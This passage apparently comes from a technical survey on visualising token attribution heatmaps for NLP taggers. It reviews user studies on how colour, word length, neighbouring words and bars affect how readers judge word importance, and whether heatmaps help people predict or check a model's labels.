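Alexander and colleagues then put a coloured box behind each word, padding the shorter words so that all boxes at a given font size were the same size. Word length no longer had a significant effect, and accuracy stayed above 90% even in the hardest condition. They took the idea from an earlier study of text with coloured backgrounds, in which people misjudged how many words had a given colour when the area of that colour was misleading.

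Font size is a bad way to show attribution scores in running text. Clicking from "Jordan" to "Amman" would change the scores and resize every word, so the lines would break differently and the reader would lose their place. Background shading avoids this, but the width of a word may still affect how strong its score looks, because "Amman" covers more of the screen than "in" at the same shade. Boxes of equal width would leave awkward gaps in a sentence, but they fit well in a table with one word per column.

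#### Effects on reading

Huth, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, had 12 people read short articles about animals, with and without highlights, and answer a question about each from memory. The highlights marked about half of the facts. Reading took between 50 and 55 seconds on average with or without them. Accuracy was lowest with highlights, at 40%, but the differences weren't significant, and a study this small can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Participants felt significantly more rushed when the text had highlights.

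In a second experiment, the same people took 52 seconds on average to read texts with tiny charts beside the words, significantly less than the 64 seconds they took for plain text. This offers some support for showing scores as small bars, which Schuff and colleagues tested with readers. But the charts illustrated percentages from the articles, whereas a bar for an attribution score would add information about the model that isn't in the sentence.

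### When colour already marks the label

A heatmap should use background colour, and labels should use a different mark. If labels also use background colour, with blue for places and orange for people, the reader can't tell whether a blue "Amman" means that the model labelled it as a place or that the word favoured the place label for "Jordan". Mixing the label and heatmap colours is worse, because the result may match neither legend.

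One option is an outline around each name. It stays visible on any shade and can enclose several words, with the type printed beside it as "LOC" or "PER". However, borders attract attention. Johnson reports that they may have done well in the search task because they make a word look larger. "Jordan" and "Amman" would then stand out in every heatmap, even if "Amman" scored zero.

*Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, found that readers considered underlines significantly less distracting than background colours or larger fonts. They rated underlines and background colours about equally easy to follow (4.04 and 3.96).

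Even underlining a word affects how people read it. *Blue hypertext is a perfect design decision* (2016) tracked readers' eyes as they read sentences containing a blue or underlined word. Readers took no longer to read the marked word the first time, but they spent more time rereading it. Label colours are also harder to tell apart on thin lines, so the label type should again appear as text.

The caption readers liked coloured text best, which suggests colouring the letters of each name by type. This works well on a plain page, but over a heatmap the contrast would depend on both the text colour and the shade behind it, so the developer would have to check every combination. Coloured text suits attribution scores even less, because a word with a score of zero would have to be either invisible or black, and if it were black, stronger scores would have to look lighter.

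The cleanest solution is to use separate rows, with the labels in one row and the heatmap in another.

| | Jordan | signed | the | treaty | in | Amman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | LOC | O | O | O | O | LOC |
| Score for "Jordan" | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With separate rows, nothing overlaps and every cell can have the same width. But the rows take up more space, a long sentence has to wrap, and the reader has to look back and forth between rows. For running text, a reasonable compromise is to give every name a thin underline and a printed type, and to outline only the name whose label the heatmap explains. The outline shows which label the shades refer to, which is the first thing a reader needs to know.

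### Showing heatmaps for several labels

The simplest layout shows one heatmap at a time. The reader clicks on "Jordan" and sees six shades, then clicks on "Amman" and sees six others. The sentence remains readable and needs no extra space. With occlusion, the software can compute every heatmap in advance, so the shades change immediately. However, the reader has to compare the heatmaps for two labels from memory.

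A row for each label makes the comparison visible. In the table below, parentheses mark a labelled word's own score. Most of the scores for "Amman" were made up for this table.

| Label explained | Jordan | signed | the | treaty | in | Amman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" as a place | (0.8) | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "Amman" as a place | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | (3.0) |

Each column shows how much one word contributed to the label of each name. "Treaty" contributed three times as much to the label of "Jordan" as to the label of "Amman", while "in" mattered mainly for "Amman". This layout works well for two to five names. The rows should share one colour range because readers will compare them directly.

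A full matrix has a row for each token's label and a column for each input token, so a 20-token sentence needs 400 cells and a 50-token sentence needs 2,500. Most of these cells are of little interest. If the 20-token sentence contains two one-token names, the other 18 rows, or 360 cells, show why a token isn't part of a name.

Each word's score for its own label falls on the diagonal. As in a single heatmap, these scores can make the others look faint, so the diagonal should show numbers instead of shades.

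The matrix still helps developers find patterns. A full stop that affects every label in the sentence would appear as a dark column, and a tagger that relies mainly on the previous word would produce a dark line beside the diagonal. Both are hard to notice in heatmaps viewed one at a time.

#### ELIA's matrix

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* evaluated a matrix heatmap with readers. The heatmap has input tokens along one side and the language model's generated tokens along the other. Users can choose gradients, integrated gradients or occlusion, and ELIA shows a machine-written explanation with the result. It numbers repeated tokens so that the first and second full stops, for example, have different labels.

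The study's participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. They spent about an hour on three pages, one with the heatmap and two with other analyses of the model, and rated each page on a five-point scale. The heatmap's ease of use received the lowest median rating in the study, 3, while a three-dimensional plot on another page received a 5 for clarity. In interviews, participants described heatmaps as abstract and confusing and asked for summaries and tooltips.

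Yet the participants answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, with novices averaging 95% across the three pages and the most experienced group 100%. So people may find a display unpleasant to use and still answer questions about it correctly, at least when the questions are easy and a written explanation is available. The study didn't compare the matrix with another layout of the same scores, so it can't show whether a single row would have been clearer. Its results are still a reason to be cautious about showing readers the matrix first.

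Most readers should see one heatmap at a time by default, with a button that pins a row so that the next one appears below it. The full matrix can be a separate view for developers.

### Larger and smaller units

A heatmap can shade word pieces separately instead of whole words. This would show that "##man" scored slightly higher than "Am", but it would put a colour boundary inside the word. *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) used typography to mark syllables or sounds within words and measured how quickly people recognised them. Recognition times differed by up to 56 milliseconds depending on the type of mark. Marking meaningful units could help, hinder or make no difference compared with marking meaningless ones, depending on the mark's design. Word pieces often don't match syllables, so shading them separately is better left to a developer's view.

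Scores for units larger than a word can show evidence that single-word scores miss, such as the 2.2 drop in the margin when "treaty" and "Amman" are masked together. Suppose masking "in" as well lowers the margin by another 0.1. As one unit, "treaty in Amman" then scores 2.3, while the separate scores of its three words add up to 1.7.

Grouping words shortens the list of scores, but it also gives "in" the same dark shade as "treaty", so the reader can't see that "in" had very little effect. A bracket below the phrase, labelled "2.3 together", can show the joint effect while keeping the separate shades. The word whose label the heatmap explains should stay outside any group, or its own score may hide the effect of the context.

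#### CafGa

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group parts of a text themselves. It splits the text into words, sentences or paragraphs, and users can then select a phrase to separate it from the rest. It removes random combinations of groups, sends each version of the text to a language model ten times and records how often the answer stays the same. It uses these results to estimate Shapley values, which it shows in a heatmap with colours suitable for colour-blind readers.

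In one example, a model advises a customer who doesn't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Sentence-level scores show that the two relevant sentences matter, but not which facts in them the model used. After the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", the heatmap highlights those facts, and the tool's measure of fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

The measure resembles comprehensiveness. It counts the share of words removed, not the share of groups, because otherwise a user could get a good result by making the groups large. Any comparison between a word-level and a phrase-level heatmap of a tagger needs the same correction.

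Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. In the first, six people with machine learning experience and four novices created explanations for five kinds of task, including sentiment analysis and questions that required combining several facts. They then rated the tool from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Novices | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
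| Helpful for understanding the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |

In the second stage, four other people who worked with AI saw three explanations for each of ten cases, one from a first-stage participant and two from automatic methods, and chose the most helpful. They chose the participant's explanation 64% of the time. The explanation from MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the highest-scoring one, was chosen 28% of the time, and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The participants' explanations had their largest lead on questions that combined several facts, perhaps because people kept the phrase for each fact whole while the automatic methods split it.

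This evidence shows only what four judges preferred. They may have preferred explanations whose phrases matched their own idea of the reasoning, which is again a matter of plausibility, and they didn't have to use the explanations to predict anything or find a mistake. Novices also found the tool hard to use, which suggests that casual readers shouldn't have to make the groups themselves. A developer could prepare the groups for them, for instance from the sentence's grammatical structure, as Boyle and colleagues describe in earlier work.

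### Showing words that work together

Phrases of neighbouring words can't represent every joint effect. "Jordan" and "treaty" are two words apart, and grouping everything from one to the other would include "signed", which favours the other label. The pairwise explanations that Sun describes can connect distant words, and they take two forms:

- pairs of tokens, as a matrix of scores a_ij, where a_ij is the contribution of the interaction between tokens i and j
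- pairs of spans, as a list of (s_p, s_q, w_pq), where w_pq is the importance of the interaction between the spans s_p and s_q

In Sun's fact-checking example, one important token pair might be "USA" and "California". A span pair could connect "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is much more informative. One method finds span pairs by building a network of token interactions and searching for tightly connected groups in it.

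For a tagger, the results of occlusion are enough to calculate a simple interaction score for two words:

interaction = F(x) − F(x without i) − F(x without j) + F(x without both)

For "Jordan" and "treaty", this gives 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. The positive value means the words contribute more together than separately. For "treaty" and "Amman", it gives 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.6, because the two words are partly redundant.

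These signs have a different meaning from those in the heatmap. The −0.6 isn't evidence for a person, so showing it in red would mislead readers. Using solid lines for words that work together and dashed lines for words that overlap would avoid this confusion, as would printing a note on each line.

Showing every pair of words isn't practical. The treaty sentence has 15 pairs, and a 20-word sentence has 190 for each of its 20 labels, or 3,800 in total. A matrix of the pairs for one label would also look much like a matrix of labels by inputs, although its cells mean something different.

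It is better to draw curved lines above the sentence for the two or three strongest pairs, and only after the reader selects a label. Selecting "Jordan" could show a solid line from "Jordan" to "treaty" and a dashed one from "treaty" to "Amman". Pointing at the dashed line could show the note about what happens when both words are hidden.

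## How readers interpret the shades

Readers must judge from each shade how much the word mattered. In experiments, people follow the shades closely, but other features of the text also influence their judgements.

The evidence comes mainly from five experiments by overlapping teams. In all of them, people read heatmaps for tasks with one label per sentence, not heatmaps from a tagger.

### Three rating studies

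In three studies, Schuff and colleagues showed people sentences with words shaded from white to red and asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?"

| Study | Participants | Ratings | Sentences | Supposed task of the model | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 7,500 | English reviews | Positive or negative? | Random |
| Second | 25 | 3,750 | German | Fact-checking | Random |
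| Third | 60 | 9,000 | English reviews | Positive or negative? | Integrated gradients |

Each participant rated one randomly chosen word in each of 150 sentences. In the first two studies, the software shaded the words using random scores instead of a model's, and drew new scores for each participant. Long words were therefore no more likely to be dark than short ones, so if they got higher ratings, the scores couldn't be the reason. A real model's scores could have caused such a difference, because the words that matter for a task may also tend to be long.

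Schuff and colleagues used a fixed-width font, so the coloured area behind a word was proportional to its number of letters. They gave no practice sentences because they wanted to see how ratings changed with experience. Three trap sentences later in the session caught people who weren't paying attention.

### Separating the shade from other influences

No rating is objectively correct, since no rule makes a shade of 0.6 a 4 rather than a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked whether words with the same shade get different ratings depending on some other feature, such as their length.

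They answered it with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model (GAMM). This statistical model assumes that each reader has an impression of a word's importance on a continuous hidden scale, and that the impression is a sum of separate effects:

impression = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for the participant and the sentence

Each f is a curve that the software fits to the ratings. It can bend, so an effect may rise and then fall, but the fitting procedure flattens it unless the data justify a bend. The studies by Schuff and colleagues also included terms for pairs of features, to capture cases where the effect of length depends on the shade. The participant adjustments account for people who rate everything highly and people whose ratings rise more steeply with the shade.

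Six thresholds then divide the hidden scale into seven ratings. In the first study they were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. A word with a predicted impression of 5.0 would most often get a 4, and one at 5.3 a 5. The thresholds are about 2 units apart on average, so the size of an effect can be expressed in rating points.

### What changed the ratings

The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings in the first study. Schuff's dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (2024), which includes these studies, plots the fitted curves. The curve for the shade covers at least 10 units, or about five rating points, and rises steadily except near the darkest shades. The plots for the other significant features cover only about 1 unit each, including the uncertainty around the curves, so each feature shifted ratings by roughly half a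 point at most.

Those smaller effects were:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area. They have no full explanation for the fall, but found that the effect of length also depended on the shade, the word's frequency and how many sentences the person had already seen.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A longer sentence usually contains a wider range of shades, which may make people more reluctant to give any one word a very high rating.
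- **Order of presentation.** Ratings rose over the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence. People may have held back at first to leave room for darker words later.
- **Rank within the sentence.** A word got a lower rating when more of its neighbours were darker, even if its own shade was the same. Random scores make this visible, because a medium shade is sometimes the darkest in its sentence and sometimes the palest.
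- **The word's own sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same shade.

Word length could mislead readers when two words have similar shades. Roughly, if the full range of shades changes a word's apparent importance by 10 units and length changes it by 1, length can cancel out a difference of about a tenth of the colour scale. For example, "By" with a shade value of 0.50 and "Portugal" with 0.45 could look equally important. Length should make little difference in the treaty sentence, because "Jordan", "signed", "treaty" and "Amman" all have five or six letters and "in" is much paler than all four.

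The rank effect matters when deciding whether to use one colour range for a whole dataset, because a shared range only helps if readers notice that one sentence is paler overall than another. The first study suggests they do, since the shade itself influenced readers much more than its rank. But these readers had seen dozens of sentences in a row, and someone who opens a single heatmap can compare it only with the legend.

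Participants also differed significantly in how high they rated words overall and in how steeply their ratings rose with the shade. Two readers can therefore see the same shading on "treaty" and judge its importance differently, even if the word's length influences neither of them.

In the optional comments, some participants treated very pale shades as no colour at all. One gave a word a 1 because it seemed to have no colour, although the software had given every word a score. In a tagger's heatmap, a reader may likewise assume that a pale word such as "in" has a score of exactly zero, and only a printed number would correct the mistake.

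### Which effects replicated

The second and third studies partly repeated the first. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then tested most of the same features in two experiments with English Wikipedia sentences, one using random scores and the other SHAP values. The table shows which features had a significant effect in each experiment. For the third study, it includes only results for the ordinary heatmap, which participants saw for a third of the sentences.

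| Feature | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Word's own sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |
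| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length was the only feature that affected ratings every time, but the shape of its effect differed between languages. In German, ratings levelled off at around 15 letters, possibly because German words are longer and readers are used to compounds. The order effect was nearly as consistent, though in German it levelled off about halfway through the session.

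The evidence for sentence length is weaker than the first two studies suggested, since three later tests found no significant effect. Rank is harder to judge because it was significant with both kinds of real scores but in only one of three experiments with random scores. A nonsignificant result may also just reflect a small sample, particularly in the German study.

One entry differs from the published summary. Jacovi and colleagues write that the capitalisation effect appeared with both SHAP values and random scores, but their test for SHAP was not significant (p = 0.71).

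Capitalisation matters to developers because most of the names a tagger labels have capital letters. In the German study, an initial capital raised the impression of importance by 0.41 units, about a quarter of a rating point. German capitalises every noun, so this result may reflect an effect of nouns more than of names. Writing the whole word in capitals raised the impression of importance by 1.91 units, or about one point, but that estimate is very uncertain.

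### Reading one's own opinion into the shades

The sentiment effect suggests that when people are asked what mattered to the model, their answers partly reflect what would matter to them. Schuff and colleagues connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge something by whether it fits what one already believes.

The comments support that interpretation. One participant gave a red-shaded full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Another gave a surname a 1 and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". German participants made similar remarks.

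The German ratings are also consistent with this. At the same shade, participants rated time words, such as "today", about one point higher than punctuation marks, and numbers about 0.8 points higher. They thought the model was checking facts, and times and numbers matter when a person does that. In the first English study, where the supposed task was to judge reviews, grammatical role had no significant effect.

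The bias may be weaker with real explanations. In the third study, where the scores came from an actual model, the sentiment effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Random scores often put dark shades on words that make no sense as evidence, and readers may rely more on their own opinion when a heatmap looks absurd.

If belief bias does carry over to taggers, it is most harmful when a tagger relies on a token that it shouldn't, which is also when the heatmap is most useful. For example, a dark shade on the full stop should alert a developer to a fault, but a reader who thinks punctuation can't matter may discount it and look at "treaty" instead. A line of text such as "strongest influence: the full stop" would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of the display, although none of these studies tested one.

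### Bars and corrected colours

The third study compared the ordinary heatmap with two alternatives. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each display.

The first alternative replaced the shading with a bar for each word. The bars were equally wide regardless of word length, and the top and bottom of the drawing area marked 1 and 0. This gave readers fixed reference points that shading lacks.

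The second kept the shading but adjusted it to cancel out the biases that the first study had found. The procedure uses the GAMM from that study to predict how important each word will look:

1. It predicts the impression p of the word in its actual sentence.
2. It predicts the impression p_ref that the word's original score would give in a fixed reference context.
3. It calculates the bias b = p − p_ref. If b is positive, the word looks too important and the procedure makes it slightly paler. If b is negative, it makes the word slightly darker.

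Changing one word's shade alters the ranks of all the others, so the procedure repeats these steps for every word over many rounds, making smaller changes each time. The statistical model predicts that this removed 94.9% of the bias for "Great people!", but only new ratings could show whether the correction worked on readers.

| Feature with a significant effect | Ordinary heatmap | Bars | Corrected colours |
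|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes, in a different way |
| Order of presentation | no | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word's own sentiment | no | no | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |

Bars removed the word-length effect, which is consistent with the coloured area causing it. They did not remove the rank effect, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed reference points to help. People apparently compare the words in a sentence with one another even when they can read each value against a scale. Scores and ratings had a similar overall relation for bars and shades, though bars lowered ratings by about 0.4 points.

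The colour correction did less well. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the order effect, since ratings stayed nearly constant over the session. But the ordinary heatmap in this study had no significant order effect either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to remove. With the correction, word length still distorted ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length and sentiment had significant effects that were absent with the ordinary heatmap. Overall ratings rose by about 0.7 points.

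The reference context is a possible cause. From 10,001 random contexts, the procedure picked one with a typical predicted impression, which had a word of 24.6 letters in a sentence of 4.1 words. The first study had excluded words of 20 letters or more when fitting its GAMM, so the prediction for the reference word was an extrapolation. A more ordinary reference might have worked better.

A more basic drawback of corrected colours in a tagger's heatmap is that two words with the same score can have different shades, because the software adjusts each shade for the word and the sentence around it. The legend then no longer gives the score. The adjustment would also have to be based on ratings of tagger heatmaps, and no such ratings exist yet. Bars, or a table with cells of equal width, are better ways to limit the effect of word length. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations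 and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool that shades words by how distinctive they are, and mentions the length bias but doesn't correct for it.

Bars also have drawbacks. In a later experiment with 200 people, Schuff showed predictions from a simple sentiment classifier with a heatmap, with bars or with no explanation. Some participants could also type in their own sentences. People who saw heatmaps rated the classifier as more predictable than people who saw bars did. Among participants who couldn't type in sentences, those who saw bars rated it as less predictable than those who saw no explanation. These ratings of perceived predictability had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how well people predicted the classifier's output.

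*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared ways of showing a model's attention weights in medical documents. Readers reported a higher workload with bars or changes in the lightness of the words than with background colour, and they reported the most frustration and effort with bars. The study did not measure whether they read the values correctly.

Bars also need a visible scale. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), a paper on marking biased language in news, concludes from earlier work that readers can estimate size accurately from bars but find the values hard to interpret without reference points.

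For a tagger, background colour is still more comfortable than bars for reading a sentence. Bars are worth offering as a second view for comparing close scores, such as 0.8 for "Jordan" and 0.7 for "Amman". They would have to extend in two directions to show negative scores like the −0.5 for "signed", and the bars in these studies did not.

### The effect of neighbouring words

A word's length depends on that word alone, while its rank depends on the whole sentence. Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the words directly beside a word also affect how important it looks. For example, a pale "York" might look more important than its shade implies when it follows a dark "New".

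The researchers analysed ratings from 100 people, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values. Both groups answered the same rating question and believed that the model was deciding whether each of 150 Wikipedia sentences stated a fact. The SHAP values came from a real language model and never exceeded 0.405, so the researchers rescaled them to use the full colour range.

The statistical model had the same form as before, with four added terms, one for each combination of the neighbour's side (left or right) and its relationship to the word (same phrase or unrelated). Each term described how a rating depended on the word's own shade and on the difference between that shade and the neighbour's. A word and its neighbour counted as a phrase, such as "ice hockey" or "New Zealand", if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in a large collection of Wikipedia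 text.

The shade of a neighbouring word can raise or lower a reader's rating of a word's importance. The effect is called *assimilation* when a darker neighbour makes the word look more important or a paler one makes it look less important, and *contrast* when a darker neighbour makes it look less important.

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation at medium shades (p = 0.038) | not significant (p = 0.49) |
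| Left, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.002) | not significant (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | not significant (p = 0.58) | assimilation at pale shades, contrast at medium ones (p = 0.01) |
| Right, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.049) | not significant (p = 0.06) |

The results with random scores suggest that the left neighbour's shade affects how English readers see a word's shade, because they reach the neighbour first. Readers seem to take in the two words together if they belong to the same phrase, which makes their shades look more alike; otherwise, the shades contrast. Jacovi and colleagues cite psychological research in which attention to the whole leads to assimilation and attention to detail leads to contrast.

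But the second experiment doesn't support that account. The three effects that were significant with random scores weren't significant with SHAP values, and the only effect that was significant with SHAP values hadn't been with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues still see general agreement between the experiments, because in both, the two sides differed from each other and phrases differed from unrelated words. They suggest the details differed because neighbouring words' SHAP values depend on one another, whereas random scores don't.

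Chance is another possible explanation. Two of the three effects with random scores have p-values close to 0.05, and neither would pass a stricter threshold of 0.0125, which adjusts for testing four terms. The SHAP experiment also had only slightly more than half as many participants, so it could have missed effects of the same size. However, the patterns with random scores stayed much the same when the researchers changed the definition of a phrase, which supports the findings. A cautious conclusion is that neighbours probably influence how people read a shade, but nobody can yet predict in which direction.

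#### Names of several words

Taggers often label names of several words, many of which would count as phrases in this study. For example, "Udo Dirkschneider", a singer's name, was among the pairs with the strongest association. Neighbour effects could therefore be common in tagger heatmaps, although no experiment has tested this.

In a heatmap for the label of "Amman" in "Michael Jordan signed the treaty in Amman", "Michael" might have a shade value of 0.8 and "Jordan" 0.4. If readers behave as they did with random scores, the darker shade of "Michael" will make "Jordan" look more important than it was. If they behave as they did with SHAP values, the shade of "Michael" will have no clear effect on how they read "Jordan", but the shade of "Jordan" may affect how they read the first name when that has a medium or pale shade.

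In either case, readers may misjudge how importance is divided between the words of a name. This matters little if they only want to know whether the person's name affected the label of "Amman". The display can then give the whole name one shade, based on the effect of masking both words together. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing scores word by word, but they didn't compare word-level heatmaps with phrase-level ones.

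Readers sometimes need to see the words of a name separately. When the tagger split "Golden State Warriors" into a location and a group, a developer would want to know how much each word contributed to the wrong label on "golden". In such cases, the words should keep separate shades with the scores printed below them, because nearby colours don't affect how readers interpret a number. An underline joining the words might make readers group them more strongly and increase any assimilation between their shades.

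### How far the results apply

The participants were mostly crowdworkers with no special knowledge of language models. Experts might read the shades more literally because they know what an attribution score is. They also tend to have firmer opinions about which words should matter, which could strengthen belief bias. The rating studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

Self-reported ratings are also an imperfect measure of what people see. The participant who gave the red full stop a 3 noted that the model had marked it red, so this person read the colour correctly but gave a rating that reflected disagreement or doubt. Some apparent misreadings may therefore come from misunderstanding the question or disbelieving the heatmap. The word-length effect is harder to explain this way, since few people would claim that a word matters more because it is long, and the effect disappeared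 with bars.

The answers also had no consequences. A half-point shift in how important a word looks, on a seven-point scale, may not affect whether a person accepts or rejects a label. Someone looking for a mistake might scan for the two or three darkest words and never form an opinion about the others. The rating task had participants consider one word at a time, including words that an ordinary reader would skip.

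Tagger heatmaps differ from these displays in ways that could matter more than word length. Schuff and colleagues used only one colour, so their studies can't show whether people see a red −0.5 and a blue 0.5 as equally strong, or whether a blue word beside a red one produces a stronger contrast. Their participants also never had to remember which label the shades explained. A reader who clicks from "Jordan" to "Amman" has to remember that the shades now explain the label for "Amman", and could misread every shade by thinking it explains the label for "Jordan".

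Jacovi and colleagues call their study only a proof of existence. It shows that surrounding words can influence lay readers in one realistic setting. They advise developers either to test their own setting or to assume the effects will carry over to it. Their replication isn't fully independent, because Schuff and Jacovi were joint first authors of both papers.

Research on image heatmaps has a similar gap. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) observes that most user studies keep the display fixed and test how well explanations help people reason about predictions, so perception gets less attention. Eye-tracking could help separate perception from opinion by showing whether people look longer at long words or skip shaded punctuation. No published study appears to have tracked readers' eyes on a token heatmap for that purpose, or to have repeated the rating experiments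 with people who build taggers.

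## Whether heatmaps help people judge predictions

A reader can interpret every shade correctly and still be no better at deciding whether "Jordan" really is a place. The rating studies by Schuff and colleagues measured biases in how people read shades, such as the effect of word length, but not how people then judged a prediction. Other studies do look at this, and they measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

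- predicting the model's output: can someone who sees the sentence and the shades, but not the label, tell that the model chose "place"?
- detecting errors: can someone who also sees the label tell whether it is right?
- making a better final decision: do people who have the heatmap end up with more correct labels, or reach them faster?
- liking the explanation: do people find the heatmap clear, helpful or convincing?

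A heatmap can help readers guess which label a model chose but mislead them about whether that label is correct. Dark shades on "treaty" and "Amman" make it easy to guess that the model labelled "Jordan" as a place. The same shades may also lead a reader to accept that label in a sentence where Jordan is a person.

None of the experiments below used a tagger. The text experiments that measured people's accuracy with a model's predictions used BERT, a language model from 2018, so their figures come from an older generation of systems. The one study from 2026 collected only ratings.

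### Predicting the model's output

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tested how well readers could predict a model's output with the help of an explanation, a measure called simulatability. Their ten participants had degrees in computational linguistics but little or no experience of explanation methods. BERT models had classified 80 film reviews as positive or negative and 120 news stories by topic. Participants read each text with one of four displays and guessed the model's label. The displays were a red and blue heatmap, an extract of words chosen by a separate method (for reviews only), template sentences that named the highest-scoring words, and an explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from the scores. The importance scores came from integrated gradients.

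| Display | Reviews, all | Reviews, model wrong | News, all | News, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Extract | 85.9% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

The columns for all texts are hard to interpret because the study didn't test participants without an explanation. A participant could ignore the heatmap, work out the true label from the review and answer correctly whenever the model was right.

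The columns for wrong predictions are more informative. Someone who always gave the true label would score zero there, so 74.5% suggests that the heatmap conveyed the model's prediction. Some participants may also have misclassified an ambiguous review the same way the model did.

Conveying the label is still easier than explaining it. The software computed each heatmap for the label the model chose, so a reader can infer "negative" from a strong red on an insult. A tagger's heatmap could reveal the label almost completely. If the legend reads "Favours place" and "Favours person", a reader only has to see which colour dominates. A harder test would be to show people some heatmaps and then ask them what the model will do with a new, unshaded sentence.

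Accuracy also depended on how concentrated the scores were. In texts where the words named in the template sentences covered an above-average share of the total score, accuracy with the heatmap rose to 94.4% for reviews and 85.3% for news. A heatmap with two or three dark words is probably easier to use than one with a dozen medium-shaded ones.

#### Seven methods, 800 workers

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed crowd workers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scored words of a text and replaced the rest with dots, so that workers could not rely on the full text. The workers then guessed the text's category or answered "I don't know". Five workers judged each item, and the most common answer counted.

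The first 400 workers saw 100 film reviews and 100 news stories that BERT had classified correctly, so the model's label was also the true label. The table gives the percentage of texts that workers recognised. The overall score is an average weighted towards the shorter selections.

| Source of the words | Reviews, 5 words | Reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
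| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 56 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Gradient times input | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |

The choice of method made a large difference. Workers recognised about three quarters of the texts from five words chosen by integrated gradients, while LIME's overall scores were lower than those of random words.

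LIME does far better in masking tests. Lu and colleagues compare their results with published comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on film reviews. LIME came first on both measures, while the other methods ranked in roughly the same order as with the crowd workers. LIME finds words whose removal changes the output, and those words needn't mean anything to a person. But Lu and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which may have hurt LIME in particular, since its scores depend on how many random maskings it uses.

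Showing workers more words sometimes made the label harder to recognise. With integrated gradients, workers recognised the label of 28 of the 100 reviews from a short selection of words but failed with a longer one. In one negative review, "problem" was among the first five words selected and revealed the label, but "well" in a longer selection seems to have misled people. Colouring more than the top few words in a heatmap therefore won't necessarily make the label easier to understand.

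The experiment measures whether people can guess the right label from the top words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Workers saw neither shades nor the surrounding text, so the experiment has little to do with reading shades.

### Detecting wrong predictions

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 400 workers and 200 texts that BERT had misclassified. Workers again tried to identify the true label. With five words from integrated gradients, they correctly labelled 21 of 100 reviews, compared with 74 in the first experiment, and 50 of 100 news stories, compared with 79.

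Lu and colleagues take the drop as a good sign for the scores. If BERT called a negative review positive, the words that influenced it ought to look positive, and a developer could use them to learn what went wrong. However, random words also did worse than before, at 19 and 15, which suggests that the misclassified texts were harder to begin with. The published figures also don't separate people who chose the model's wrong label from people who answered "I don't know". Participants never saw the model's predictions, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would notice a wrong one.

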